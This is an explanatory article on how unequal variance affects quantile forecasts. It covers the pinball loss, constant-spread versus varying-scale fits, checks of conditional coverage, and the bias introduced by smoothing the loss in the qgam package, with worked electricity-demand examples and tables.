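# Unequal variance in quantile forecasting: how it distorts estimates and intervals, and when to model it

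## What are quantile forecasts, and what does unequal variance mean for them?

A quantile forecast is a value that the outcome should fall at or below with a stated probability. If a utility's 0.9-quantile forecast for tomorrow evening's electricity demand is 1,064 megawatts (MW), there should be a 90% chance that demand is at or below 1,064 MW. Forecasts of several quantiles, such as the 0.05-, 0.5- and 0.95-quantiles, describe how uncertain the outcome is.

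The uncertainty in a forecast often changes with conditions. Demand is harder to predict in a heatwave than on a mild day, and share prices swing more in a crisis. Statisticians call this heteroscedasticity, meaning that the variance of the outcome changes with the covariates, the variables (such as temperature or hour of the day) used to make the prediction. Heteroscedasticity moves the quantiles the forecaster wants to predict. It also changes how much information each past observation provides about them, which is a separate problem and easier to overlook.

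### Why anyone would forecast a quantile

Standard measures of forecast error treat a forecast that is 100 MW too high the same as one that is 100 MW too low. But for a utility, a forecast that is too low may leave it short of supply, while one that is too high makes it commit unneeded generation (*Reliable Grid Forecasting*, 2026). Électricité de France (EDF), France's main electricity producer, faces very lopsided costs from these errors. *Fast calibrated additive quantile regression* (Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to differences in how long plants take to start, fuel that gets more expensive as production rises, and financial penalties from regulators for producing too much or too little.

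Suppose that every unit by which the forecast is too low costs c_low, and every unit by which it is too high costs c_high. Write F(q) for the probability that the outcome is at or below q. Now raise the forecast q by one small unit. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above q, and the change saves c_low. With probability F(q) the outcome lies below, and the change costs c_high. Raising the forecast pays until the two balance, c_low{1 − F(q)} = c_high F(q), which gives

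F(q) = τ = c_low / (c_low + c_high).

The best forecast is therefore the τ-quantile, and the ratio of the costs fixes τ.

For example, a producer might have to decide tonight how much power to schedule for one hour tomorrow. Demand is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 MW and a standard deviation of 50 MW. Each megawatt-hour of shortfall costs €90 and each megawatt-hour of surplus costs €10, so the schedule with the lowest expected cost is the τ = 90/(90 + 10) = 0.9 quantile of demand. The 0.9-quantile of a standard normal variable is 1.28, which gives a schedule of 1,000 + 1.28 × 50 ≈ 1,064 MW and an expected cost of about €880. Scheduling the mean would cost about €2,000 on average, even though the mean is the forecast with the smallest expected squared error.

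Expensive shortfalls can also lower τ. A wind producer who sells tomorrow's output in advance falls short when the forecast was too high. Wen and Pinson (2025), in *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering*, give the best offer as the ψ⁺/(ψ⁺ + ψ⁻) quantile of output, where ψ⁺ and ψ⁻ are the penalties per unit for producing more and less than the offer. With ψ⁺ = €10 and ψ⁻ = €90, the producer should offer the 0.1-quantile. Pinson (2013), in *Wind Energy*, derives the same rule for the Scandinavian power market and notes that it is a variant of the newsvendor problem, the textbook question of how much stock to buy before knowing the demand.

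The same reasoning applies to reserve power. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost of c_R to each kilowatt of reserve, needed or not, and c_S to each kilowatt of shortfall. Compared with holding the right amount, one kilowatt too few costs an extra c_S − c_R and one too many costs an extra c_R, so τ = 1 − c_R/c_S. If reserve costs a tenth as much as shortfall, the operator should hold reserve equal to the 0.9-quantile of the largest upward deviation from the schedule.

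*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) stresses that τ depends on the user's own costs. Two users of the same forecast may therefore need different quantiles. The costs can also change which model is best. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) compares solar forecasts by a penalty on hourly commitments, which can be heavier for over-commitment than for under-commitment. In that comparison, a single gradient-boosting model had a lower commitment cost than a weighted combination of models, even though its root-mean-square error was larger.

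### The pinball loss

The quantile that a forecaster needs is nearly always a conditional one. Let F(y | x) be the distribution of the outcome when the covariates take the values x. The conditional τ-quantile μ_τ(x) is the smallest y for which F(y | x) ≥ τ. To estimate it, statisticians use the pinball loss, an asymmetric loss made of two straight lines. For a forecast q and an error u = y − q,

ρ_τ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0.

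This is the producer's cost divided by c_low + c_high. At τ = 0.9, each megawatt of shortfall counts 0.9 and each megawatt of surplus counts 0.1.

Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, proves in a few lines that the quantile minimises the expected loss. Leaving x out of the notation, and assuming that the outcome has a density, the expected loss is

E ρ_τ(y − q) = τ ∫_{y>q} (y − q) dF(y) + (1 − τ) ∫_{y<q} (q − y) dF(y),

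and its derivative with respect to q is

−τ{1 − F(q)} + (1 − τ)F(q) = F(q) − τ.

The derivative is negative below the τ-quantile, positive above it, and zero where F(q) = τ.

The forecaster replaces the expectation with an average over past observations and looks for the curve μ(x) that minimizes the average of ρ_τ{y_i − μ(x_i)}. This is quantile regression, which Bassett and Koenker (1978) introduced for linear models in *Regression Quantiles*. A fitted line with an intercept leaves roughly a share τ of the observations below it. The slope of the loss depends only on which side of the curve an observation lies, so an observation 500 MW above the curve has no more pull on it than one 5 MW above. This makes the method robust to outliers, but it also means that the plain pinball loss does not account for how noisy the conditions were when the observation arose.

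Evaluators also use the pinball loss to score forecasts after they are issued. Suppose demand turns out to be 1,050 MW. At τ = 0.9, a forecast of 1,064 MW scores 0.1 × 14 = 1.4, and a forecast of 1,000 MW scores 0.9 × 50 = 45. Had demand been 980 MW, the scores would have been 8.4 and 2. A single score is little evidence of forecast quality, so evaluators average scores over many occasions and prefer the lower average.

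The score has to match the quantity being forecast. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a skewed daily asset value whose variance changed from day to day. One forecaster knew the true variance and issued the correct conditional mean each day, while another issued 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had a slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median minimises absolute error and here the median was less than half the mean. When the informed forecaster issued the median instead, the error fell to 0.86. Gneiting also shows that the scores that match a quantile are exactly the generalised piecewise-linear functions, of which the pinball loss is the simplest.

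Averaging the pinball loss over all levels τ gives, up to a factor of two, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a common score for whole distributions. *TS-Memory* (2026) uses this link to argue that better quantiles tend to improve distributional scores too. The loss is also common in training. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed large pre-trained forecasting models. Six of the fifteen with a disclosed forecasting loss train on pinball loss, including Chronos-2 and TiRex.

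### What changing variance does to a quantile

*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) measures how spread changes for PJM, a large US grid operator. In heatwaves, the model's 90th-percentile load forecast was on average 8.3% above its median, compared with a gap of 5.1% implied by past errors in normal conditions.

The simplest description of such data is the location-scale model,

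y = α(x) + κ(x)z.

Here α(x) is the conditional mean. The scale function κ(x) is the conditional standard deviation. The noise z has mean 0, variance 1 and the same distribution at every x. To find the τ-quantile, write ξ for the τ-quantile of z and rearrange:

P(y ≤ q | x) = P{z ≤ (q − α(x))/κ(x)}.

This probability equals τ when (q − α(x))/κ(x) = ξ, so

μ_τ(x) = α(x) + κ(x)ξ.

In the producer's case, suppose κ doubles from 50 to 100 MW on a day with the same expected demand. The 0.9-quantile rises from 1,064 to 1,128 MW, the 0.1-quantile falls from 936 to 872 MW, and the median stays at 1,000 MW. A change in κ matters more the further ξ is from zero, so heteroscedasticity is mostly a problem for people who forecast tails.

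The noise need not be normal. *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model* (2025) gives the same formula for the logistic distribution. If α and κ are both linear in x, every quantile is linear in x too. *Global Inference for High Dimensional Quantile Regression with Heterogeneity* (2026) writes the quantile as x′[β + γF⁻¹(τ)], where β holds the coefficients of the centre, γ holds those of the scale, and F⁻¹(τ) is the noise quantile ξ. The slopes differ across τ, and the lines spread apart where the scale grows.

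In the location-scale model, the distance from the median to the 0.9-quantile is κ(x) times a constant. If the model holds for the PJM data, κ as a share of median load is about 8.3/5.1 ≈ 1.6 times as large in a heatwave as in normal conditions.

The model may well not hold, because it allows skewed outcomes but requires the skew to be the same at every x. In the ratio of the distance from the median up to the 0.9-quantile to the distance down to the 0.1-quantile, κ(x) cancels, so no choice of κ(x) can make the skewness change with x. Wind power violates this because output lies between zero and the farm's capacity. Near zero, output can rise a lot but hardly fall, and near capacity the reverse is true. The same issue arises to some extent in EDF's problem. Fasiolo and colleagues describe the distribution of electricity load as typically highly skewed and time-dependent, mildly so for a whole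 grid and far more in data from smart meters.

### Two kinds of interval, two kinds of coverage

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future outcome with a stated probability. The range from the 0.05- to the 0.95-quantile is a 90% prediction interval, and for the producer with κ = 50 MW it runs from 918 to 1,082 MW. More data cannot make the correct interval narrower, because demand under those conditions varies that much.

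A credible interval expresses uncertainty about the quantile curve. If the producer estimates the 0.9-quantile from 1,000 independent past hours under identical conditions, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 1,059 to 1,069 MW. This is technically a confidence interval, the frequentist counterpart, but the two nearly coincide with this much data. A hundred times as many hours would narrow the interval to about half a megawatt either side of the estimate. Demand itself would fall between 1,059 and 1,069 MW only about 4% of the time, which is not a flaw, because the interval is meant to contain the true quantile rather than the next outcome.

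For both kinds of interval, coverage is how often the interval contains its target. Average coverage is measured across all conditions together, and conditional coverage is measured under specific conditions. Suppose half of all hours are calm and half are volatile, and a nominal 90% interval covers 98% of the calm hours and 82% of the volatile ones. Its average coverage is exactly 90%, but it is too wide in calm hours and too narrow in volatile ones. With continuous covariates, hardly any two hours share the same x, so in practice evaluators sort cases into groups and check coverage in each.

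Yao and colleagues did this for the power use of a cluster of 448 AI chips, with four groups based on how full and how volatile the cluster was. One of their forecasts repeated the latest observed value and added fixed quantiles of past errors for each horizon. On the 24-hour-ahead task, its nominal 90% intervals covered 85.7% of outcomes overall but only 50.7% in the worst group. A neural network whose inputs included recent volatility covered 87.6% overall and at least 84.3% in every group. Comparing only overall coverage would therefore have missed a gap of more than 30 points in worst-group coverage. Spread is probably not the whole explanation, because repeating the last value also puts the centre of the forecast in the wrong place whenever the cluster empties for maintenance or fills up again.

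### Two ways to ignore the variance

That repeated-value forecast is a constant-spread forecast. At a given horizon, all its quantiles lie at fixed distances from the centre, so it cannot widen in a heatwave. Its τ-quantile is m(x) + c_τ, where only the centre m(x) can change with the conditions x. A producer who adds 64 MW to expected demand every day is doing the same thing.

Ordinary quantile regression has no such restriction. It fits a separate curve for each τ, so the 0.9-curve can move away from the 0.1-curve wherever the data spread out. But the fitting procedure can still assume equal variance. In the R package qgam, which implements Fasiolo and colleagues' method, this depends on two settings. The learning rate 1/σ sets the weight of the loss against the prior preference for smooth curves, and the loss smoothness h is the width over which the package rounds off the kink in the pinball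 loss. A location-only fit keeps both constant, which treats every observation as equally noisy. An error of 50 MW then counts the same on a mild day, when it is one standard deviation, as in a heatwave, when it may be half of one. A varying-scale fit lets both settings follow an estimate of κ(x).

Intervals that can widen may still have the wrong width. Yao and colleagues also trained a separate boosted-tree model for each quantile, and the resulting nominal 90% intervals covered just 63.4% of outcomes at the 24-hour horizon. Most of the training data came from a period when the cluster was less busy, and the narrow intervals fit that period. This failure differs from that of a fixed margin, which cannot widen at all. Evidence against constant-spread forecasts therefore doesn't count against location-only fits, whose quantile curves are already free to spread. Anyone arguing for the varying-scale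 fit has to show what it adds to those curves.

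## What goes wrong when a forecast assumes constant spread?

Safety stock is the extra goods a company holds in case demand exceeds its forecast. The classical formula for it assumes constant spread, since it multiplies a single standard deviation of past forecast errors by a factor for the desired service level. If the variance of the errors changes over time, a constant stock is too large in low-risk periods and too small in high-risk ones (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, 2026, *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*). Earlier studies reviewed in that paper found unequal variance in more than 80% of the industries examined and in 85% of monthly series from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

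The harm from assuming constant spread depends on how much the spread varies and on which quantile the forecaster needs. The following example is made up and uses only two kinds of day so that the loss and coverage can be calculated exactly.

### Quiet days and volatile days

Suppose outcomes are normal with a known mean of 0. The standard deviation is 1 on quiet days and 3 on volatile days, and each kind makes up half the days. The forecaster needs the 0.95-quantile, which for a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the correct forecast is 1.64 on quiet days and 4.93 on volatile days.

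Now suppose the forecaster has to issue the same number q every day. The average pinball loss is smallest when 95% of all outcomes, quiet and volatile together, fall at or below q:

½Φ(q) + ½Φ(q/3) = 0.95,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The solution is q ≈ 3.85. On a quiet day this is almost four standard deviations above the mean, so 99.99% of outcomes fall below it. Practically all the misses therefore come on volatile days, when 10% of outcomes exceed the forecast instead of 5%. Coverage is 99.99% on quiet days, 90% on volatile days and 95% on average. For a central 90% interval, from −3.85 to 3.85, the volatile-day figure drops to 80%.

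The expected pinball loss of a forecast q for a normal outcome with mean 0 is

κφ(q/κ) + q{Φ(q/κ) − τ},

where φ is the standard normal density. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) proves the formula for any mean. At the correct quantile, q = κξ, the second term vanishes and the loss is κφ(ξ) = 0.103κ. The correct forecasts thus have an expected loss of 0.103 on quiet days and 0.309 on volatile days, or 0.206 on average. The constant forecast has a loss of 0.192 on quiet days and 0.334 on volatile days. Its average is 0.263, about 28% above the optimum. For a company that pays €95 per unit of shortfall and €5 per unit of surplus, that is €26.3 a day instead of €20.6.

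Nearly four-fifths of the extra loss comes from the quiet days, even though the missed outcomes on volatile days look more serious. The forecast is too high on almost every quiet day, and the small penalties for surplus add up. The split depends on how common volatile days are. If only one day in ten is volatile, the best constant forecast drops to 1.93 and covers just 74% of volatile days, which then account for nearly nine-tenths of the extra loss.

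The table repeats the calculation for smaller differences in spread and for the case with rare volatile days. Its last column uses an approximation derived below.

| Standard deviations | Correct 0.95-quantiles | Best constant forecast | Coverage, quiet / volatile | Expected loss, constant / correct | Excess loss | Approximate excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1.64 and 4.93 | 3.85 | 99.99% / 90.0% | 0.2633 / 0.2063 | 28% | 41% |
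| 1 and 2 | 1.64 and 3.29 | 2.61 | 99.6% / 90.4% | 0.1763 / 0.1547 | 14% | 16% |
| 1 and 1.2 | 1.64 and 1.97 | 1.81 | 96.5% / 93.5% | 0.1147 / 0.1134 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 and 3, one day in ten volatile | 1.64 and 4.93 | 1.93 | 97.3% / 74.0% | 0.1528 / 0.1238 | 23% | 15% |

When standard deviations differ by 20%, the loss from assuming constant spread is about 1%, which may be too small to justify estimating κ unless data are plentiful. The loss rises to about 5% when they differ by a factor of 1.5.

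### Why mild heteroscedasticity costs little

The slope of the expected pinball loss is F(q) − τ, which is zero at the correct quantile. A small error δ therefore costs very little, and the cost grows with its square. Chen and Li (2025), in *Colorful Pinball*, give the expected excess as approximately

½ f δ²,

where f is the density of the outcome at the correct quantile. In the location-scale model with normal noise, f = φ(ξ)/κ. Wide distributions have a low density, so the same error costs less on a volatile day than on a quiet one.

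A constant forecast q has the error δ = q − κξ. Averaging over conditions, with E for the average, gives an expected excess of

½φ(ξ) E{(q − κξ)²/κ} = ½φ(ξ){q²E(1/κ) − 2qξ + ξ²E(κ)}.

This is smallest at q = ξ/E(1/κ), where it equals ½φ(ξ)ξ²{E(κ) − 1/E(1/κ)}. The correct forecasts have an expected loss of φ(ξ)E(κ). Dividing by this removes the density:

relative excess ≈ (ξ²/2) {1 − 1/[E(κ)E(1/κ)]}.

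The last step assumes that κ varies only a little. Write κ = κ₀eᵛ, where v has mean 0 and a small variance s², which is the variance of log κ. Then E(κ) ≈ κ₀(1 + s²/2) and E(1/κ) ≈ (1 + s²/2)/κ₀. Their product is about 1 + s², so the expression in braces is about s², and

**relative excess loss ≈ (ξ²/2) × Var{log κ(x)}.**

If two regimes are equally common, the variance of log κ is a quarter of the squared logarithm of the ratio of their standard deviations. For standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, this variance is 0.0083. At the 0.95-quantile, ξ²/2 is 1.35. Multiplying the two gives 1.1%, in line with the exact answer.

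The result also holds when the mean α(x) varies instead of staying at 0, as long as the forecaster knows it, because the forecast α(x) + q still has error q − κξ. It therefore applies to any constant-spread forecast with a correct centre. A forecaster who has to estimate the centre will also make errors there, which the formula leaves out.

Halving the differences in log κ cuts the harm from assuming constant spread to a quarter, because the variance of log κ depends on the squares of those differences. This may be why adjusting for variance helps some products much more than others. When Fernández-Palacios and colleagues let the spread of forecast errors depend on the size of the forecast, the benefits were selective, and service improved more where the variance depended more strongly on the forecast.

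The factor ξ² makes the excess loss grow towards the tails. With standard deviations of 1 and 3, the exact excess is 6% at the 0.75-quantile, 20% at the 0.9-quantile, 28% at the 0.95-quantile and 36% at the 0.99-quantile. At the median of a symmetric distribution, ξ is 0, so there is no excess loss. But when the noise is skewed, its median differs from its mean by an amount that grows with κ, so even a median forecast should move when the spread changes.

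The factor ξ²/2 is specific to normal noise, for which the density at the quantile equals the smallest expected loss. In general the factor is ξ²f₀(ξ)/(2L₀), where f₀ is the density of the noise z and L₀ is its smallest expected pinball loss. At the 0.95-quantile, the factor is about 0.80 for Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, and 1.35 for normal noise. More of the loss is unavoidable with Laplace noise, so ignoring mild heteroscedasticity increases the loss by a smaller proportion.

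### Where the approximation fails

With standard deviations of 1 and 3, the approximation gives an excess of 41%, while the true excess is 28%. Part of the gap comes from assuming that κ varies little. Without that assumption, the version with E(κ)E(1/κ) gives 34%.

The remaining error comes from treating the loss as quadratic. On quiet days the constant forecast is 2.2 units above the correct quantile, and few outcomes exceed it. Raising the forecast further adds at most 1 − τ = 0.05 per unit to the expected loss, so the loss there grows almost linearly. The quadratic approximation gives a quiet-day excess loss of 0.250, but the actual excess is 0.089.

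The approximation can also be too low. If only one day in ten is volatile, it gives 15%, but the true figure is 23%. The forecast is then three units below the correct quantile on volatile days. The density rises from the correct quantile towards the centre of the distribution, so the loss increases faster than the quadratic formula implies. The approximation works well when the standard deviations differ by a few tens of percent. For the larger differences in the table, the exact calculation is safer and takes only one equation.

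### Why average coverage hides the error

The best constant forecast in the example is, by definition, the number that 95% of all outcomes fall at or below. Checking whether its average coverage is 95% cannot reveal the fault, however much data there is, because the extra misses on volatile days offset the shortage of misses on quiet days. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, complained that most of the literature implicitly assumed homoscedastic errors (errors with constant variance), even when this was clearly wrong, and then tested only average coverage.

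Checking the whole distribution instead of one quantile does not solve the problem. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) reports a simulation of 10,000 outcomes whose mean changed each time. An ideal forecaster knew the current mean, while a "climatological" forecaster issued the same long-run distribution every time. Both passed a standard check, in which a histogram of where each outcome falls within its forecast distribution should be flat. The simulation varied the mean and not the spread, but the same reasoning applies when the spread varies, because a forecast equal to the long-run distribution will match the long-run record.

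Checking average coverage does reveal a cruder version of the mistake. Suppose the forecaster in the two-regime example pools all the days, finds a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.24, and assumes that outcomes are normal. The forecast at the 0.99 level is then 5.20, which outcomes exceed on 2.1% of days, about twice as often as intended, because a mixture of quiet and volatile days has heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same variance. Taking the quantile directly from past outcomes corrects the average coverage, but this check can't detect the fault that remains.

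Norway's grid operator, Statnett (2026), had this problem when forecasting the balancing power that flows through the Skagerrak cables between Norway and Denmark. The forecast errors were small when little cable capacity was available and much larger when there was plenty. One method added fixed quantiles of past errors to each forecast, using errors from data that the model had not trained on. The resulting 80% intervals covered 79.9% of about 5,600 test cases, almost exactly the target share. But the intervals did not narrow when capacity was short, and could include imports at times when importing was impossible.

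Intervals that Statnett scaled by an estimate of the local error covered slightly less, 78%, but had a better interval score, 269 against 301. This score adds the width of the interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) show in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* that it is proportional to the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends. The constant-width intervals therefore had about 12% more pinball loss, although someone choosing by average coverage would have picked them.

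Allen and colleagues also write the average interval score as the uncertainty of the outcome, minus the forecast's ability to discriminate between occasions, plus the forecast's miscalibration. They measure miscalibration relative to the information in the forecast itself. A constant interval contains no information about the day, so if its two ends are the right long-run quantiles, its miscalibration is zero. The 28% excess in the two-regime example therefore comes entirely from a failure to discriminate. A low miscalibration term alone is not evidence that a forecast has the right width on a given day.

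### Finding the error within groups

Checking coverage separately on quiet and volatile days quickly reveals the problem. Over 250 days, about a year of trading, the constant-spread forecast should produce 12.5 misses, the same number as a correct forecast. But almost none of them will fall on the 125 quiet days, where a correct forecast would have only a 0.2% chance of no misses. The 125 volatile days should have about 12.5 misses instead of 6.25.

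Checking coverage within groups exposes a constant-width interval's errors only if the groups differ in spread. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) simulated normal outcomes with mean 0 and eight covariates, only one of which affected the standard deviation. At given covariate values, the coverage of a constant-width 90% interval was off by 9.8 percentage points on average. But when the researchers grouped 1,500 test cases by similarity on all eight covariates, the groups' coverage differed from 90% by an average of only 1.6 points, slightly more than the 1.4 points for intervals of exactly the right width. Each group mixed cases with high and low variance, so the errors cancelled within groups, as they do overall.

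Grouping by interval width also failed, since every interval had the same width. The method that worked trained a classifier to predict from the covariates whether an interval would contain its outcome. If coverage is the same everywhere, the covariates should not improve these predictions. They did, and the method estimated an average error of 9.1 points.

Evaluators who do not know which covariates matter can look for clusters of misses. They can use Christoffersen's test, which checks both the overall number of misses and whether a miss on one day makes another more likely on the next. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, tried it on simulated bank returns whose variance changed gradually from day to day. The forecast was always the 1% quantile of a normal distribution with the correct long-run variance. With 250 days of data, a test of average coverage rejected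 this forecast in 21% of simulations and Christoffersen's test in 25%. Both would reject a correct forecast 5% of the time. Detection is difficult partly because a correct 1% quantile produces only two or three misses in 250 days.

Clustering tests also depend on how volatile periods are arranged in time. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, studied returns on share-index futures within the trading day. They found Christoffersen's approach inappropriate when the variance follows a periodic pattern, and used a regression-based test instead. In the two-regime example, suppose each day is quiet or volatile at random, independently of the day before. The constant forecast then misses on 5% of days, with no pattern over time, exactly as a correct forecast would. No test that uses only the sequence of misses can distinguish the two forecasts,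 even with unlimited data. The evaluator also needs information about the days, such as which ones were volatile.

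## When does unequal variance bias a fitted quantile curve?

Unequal variance can bias a fitted quantile curve when the curve is too rigid to follow the true quantile. It can also do so when the software rounds off the kink in the pinball loss by the same amount in low- and high-variance conditions, as a location-only fit in qgam does. If the curve is flexible enough and the fit uses the exact pinball loss, the estimate approaches the true quantile as data accumulate, however much the spread changes.

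### The case without bias

At each x, the expected pinball loss is smallest at the τ-quantile of the outcome at that x. A curve that can take any value at each x can reach all of these minima at once, so the true quantile curve also has the smallest average loss over all conditions. A change in κ(x) makes the expected loss steeper or flatter around its minimum but doesn't move the minimum, and neither does giving some conditions more weight than others.

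The same holds for a straight line, provided that the true quantile is linear. Fernandes, Guerre and Horta (2019), in *Smoothing quantile regressions*, set out the large-sample theory for Bassett and Koenker's estimator with a density that may vary with the covariates. The estimated coefficients are approximately normal around the true ones, with covariance matrix D⁻¹VD⁻¹/n, where

V = τ(1 − τ)E(xx′) and D = E{f(x)xx′},

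and f(x) is the density of the outcome at its τ-quantile, given x. The spread enters only through f(x). It changes the precision of the estimates, and hence the width a credible interval should have, but not the values they settle on.

The fitted slopes can reveal heteroscedasticity. Suppose expected demand rises by 10 MW for every degree above 20°C, and its standard deviation starts at 50 MW at 20°C and rises by 5 MW per degree. With normal noise, the median then rises by 10 MW per degree, the 0.9-quantile by 10 + 1.28 × 5 = 16.4 MW and the 0.1-quantile by 3.6 MW. If the standard deviation were constant, all three slopes would be 10 MW per degree. In 1982, Koenker and Bassett introduced a test for heteroscedasticity based on comparing these slopes.

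Different slopes at different quantile levels show that the distribution of demand changes with temperature, though the change could be in its skewness and not its variance. Equal slopes are weaker evidence that the spread is constant. If demand is most predictable on mild days, straight lines fitted at different levels may be parallel even though the true quantiles are farther apart in both heat and cold.

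### A curve that is too rigid

A straight line cannot match a true quantile that curves with x. Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2006) showed that quantile regression then fits the line that minimises a weighted average of its squared distance from the true quantile. The weight at each x is an average density of the outcome near that quantile.

The weights come from the excess loss. If the line misses the true quantile μ by δ at some x, this is exactly

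δ² ∫₀¹ (1 − u) f(μ + uδ | x) du.

A small error δ in the fitted quantile raises the expected pinball loss by about ½fδ², where f is the outcome's density at the true quantile. An error of a given size adds less to the loss in noisy conditions, where the density is lower, so the best line tends to have larger errors there.

If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the outcome is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 1 and 2 respectively, the true 0.9-quantiles are 1.28, 1.28 and 2.56. The straight line with the smallest expected pinball loss passes through 1.14, 1.70 and 2.27. Its coverage is 87.2%, 95.6% and 87.2%, which averages to exactly 90%. At x = 1 the line is 0.29 too low, twice the error at x = −1.

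The median in this example is flat, so a straight line would fit it perfectly. The 0.9-quantile bends only because the spread changes. A model that fits the centre of the distribution can therefore be too rigid for the tails, and a forecaster who chose the model by looking at average demand would not notice the problem.

The remedy is a more flexible curve. Reweighting the observations only moves the error from one condition to another. Additive quantile models, such as those in qgam, use splines, which are smooth curves built from simple pieces. Splines can bend to follow the data, but a penalty on wiggliness can leave them too stiff in small samples. With enough pieces, the loss eventually outweighs the penalty as data accumulate.

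### Why qgam smooths the loss

Even a perfectly flexible curve will be biased if the loss has its minimum in the wrong place. The qgam package replaces the pinball loss with the extended log-F (ELF) loss. For an error u = y − q, and multiplied by σ to put it on the same scale as the pinball loss, it is

(τ − 1)u + h log(1 + e^{u/h}).

Far from zero, the ELF loss is nearly equal to the pinball loss. They differ by h log(1 + e^{−|u|/h}), which is 0.69h at the kink but only 0.05h when the error is three times h. As h shrinks to zero, the ELF loss becomes the pinball loss. Fasiolo and colleagues named it after a related family of probability densities, but the formula is older. *Smoothed Quantile Regression with Large-Scale Inference* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2020) traces this kind of smoothing to a 1982 paper by Amemiya, who used it as a technical device for analysing median regression.

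One reason to smooth the pinball loss is speed. The loss has no derivative at its kink and no curvature anywhere else, and fast fitting methods such as Newton's need both. Exact quantile regression usually uses linear programming instead, which is slow with many covariates. One example, from He and colleagues, is a data set of US share returns with 920 covariates and 2 million training observations. On a personal computer, the standard solver in R may run out of memory or take too long to fit it.

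Too little smoothing brings the numerical problems back. In the paper that documents the *qgam* package (Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues, 2020), a fit to 1,000 simulated observations with very little smoothing (a very small h) took about 38 seconds. The criterion that the package minimises to choose the learning rate also had a jump, which the paper attributes to numerical instability.

Smoothing can also make the estimates more accurate. Under the exact loss, an observation just above the curve pulls it up with weight τ, and one just below pulls it down with weight 1 − τ, so a tiny change in the outcome can reverse the direction of the pull. The smoothed loss makes this switch gradual, so the estimate depends less on chance. Fernandes and colleagues prove that smoothing lowers the variance of the estimates by an amount proportional to h. It also adds bias that grows with h², so the squared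 bias grows with h⁴. When h is small enough, the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises, so smoothing lowers the mean squared error.

Fasiolo and colleagues compared their method with gradient boosting on the pinball loss, using simulated data with constant spread. For the 0.99-quantile, the root-mean-square error with 1,000 observations was 1.10 for the ELF fit and 1.67 for boosting. With 10,000 observations, the errors were 0.54 and 0.56. The two methods differ in more than their loss, so smoothing may account for only part of the gap. But the theory also implies that the advantage should shrink with more data, because the best h gets smaller.

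### Smoothing as added noise

The bias has a simple interpretation. Let L be a random draw from the standard logistic distribution, a symmetric bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance π²/3, independent of the outcome. He and colleagues define the smoothed loss as the average of the pinball loss over random shifts of the error. With logistic shifts of scale h, this average is exactly the ELF loss:

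E ρ_τ(u + hL) = (τ − 1)u + h log(1 + e^{u/h}).

In expectation, using the ELF loss is the same as adding logistic noise hL to every outcome and using the exact pinball loss. Without a penalty, the best fit at x is the τ-quantile of y + hL instead of the τ-quantile of y.

Differentiating the expected ELF loss with respect to the forecast q confirms this. The derivative is

E{1/(1 + e^{−(q − y)/h}) | x} − τ.

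The fraction inside the expectation is the probability that hL is at most q − y, so the derivative is P(y + hL ≤ q | x) − τ. It is zero when q is the τ-quantile of the noisier outcome, y + hL.

A constant h adds the same noise everywhere. With h = 0.2, the standard deviation of the added noise is πh/√3 ≈ 0.36. This noise raises an outcome standard deviation of 2 to only 2.03, but it raises one of 0.25 to 0.44, so most of the variation that affects the loss there comes from the added noise.

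### The size and direction of the bias

The smoothed fit q satisfies E F(q − hL | x) = τ. Expanding F around q, and using the mean and variance of L, gives

F(q | x) + (π²h²/6) f′(q | x) ≈ τ,

where f′ is the slope of the density. Near the true quantile μ, F(q | x) is about τ + f(μ | x)(q − μ), so

**q − μ ≈ −(π²h²/6) f′(μ | x)/f(μ | x).**

The bias is upward where the density is falling, as in the upper tail, and downward where it is rising, as in the lower tail. There is no bias at the median of a symmetric distribution. Fernandes and colleagues' general formula gives a bias of the same sign. The supplement to Fasiolo and colleagues' first paper switches sign conventions partway through its derivation. This doesn't affect their choice of h, which depends only on the square of the bias.

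For normal noise, f′/f at the quantile is −ξ/κ(x), and the bias becomes

π²h²ξ / {6κ(x)}.

This bias is in units of the outcome. In local standard deviations, it is π²h²ξ/{6κ(x)²}. The qgam paper describes the bias as inversely proportional to the conditional variance of the outcome. That is correct in local standard deviations, and also for the error in coverage, F(q | x) − τ, which is the measure of bias used in the package. It is not correct in units of the outcome.

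The table shows the effect of h = 0.2 on the 0.9-quantile of a normal outcome with mean 0. The exact figures are numerical solutions for the quantile of y + hL. The last column gives the sample size above which smoothing does more harm than good, as explained below.

| κ(x) | Correct quantile | Smoothed fit | Bias in local standard deviations, formula / exact | Coverage of the fit | Smoothing helps up to about |
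|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.35 / 0.92 | 98.6% | under 5 observations |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.34 / 0.29 | 94.2% | 15 observations |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 91.3% | 130 observations |
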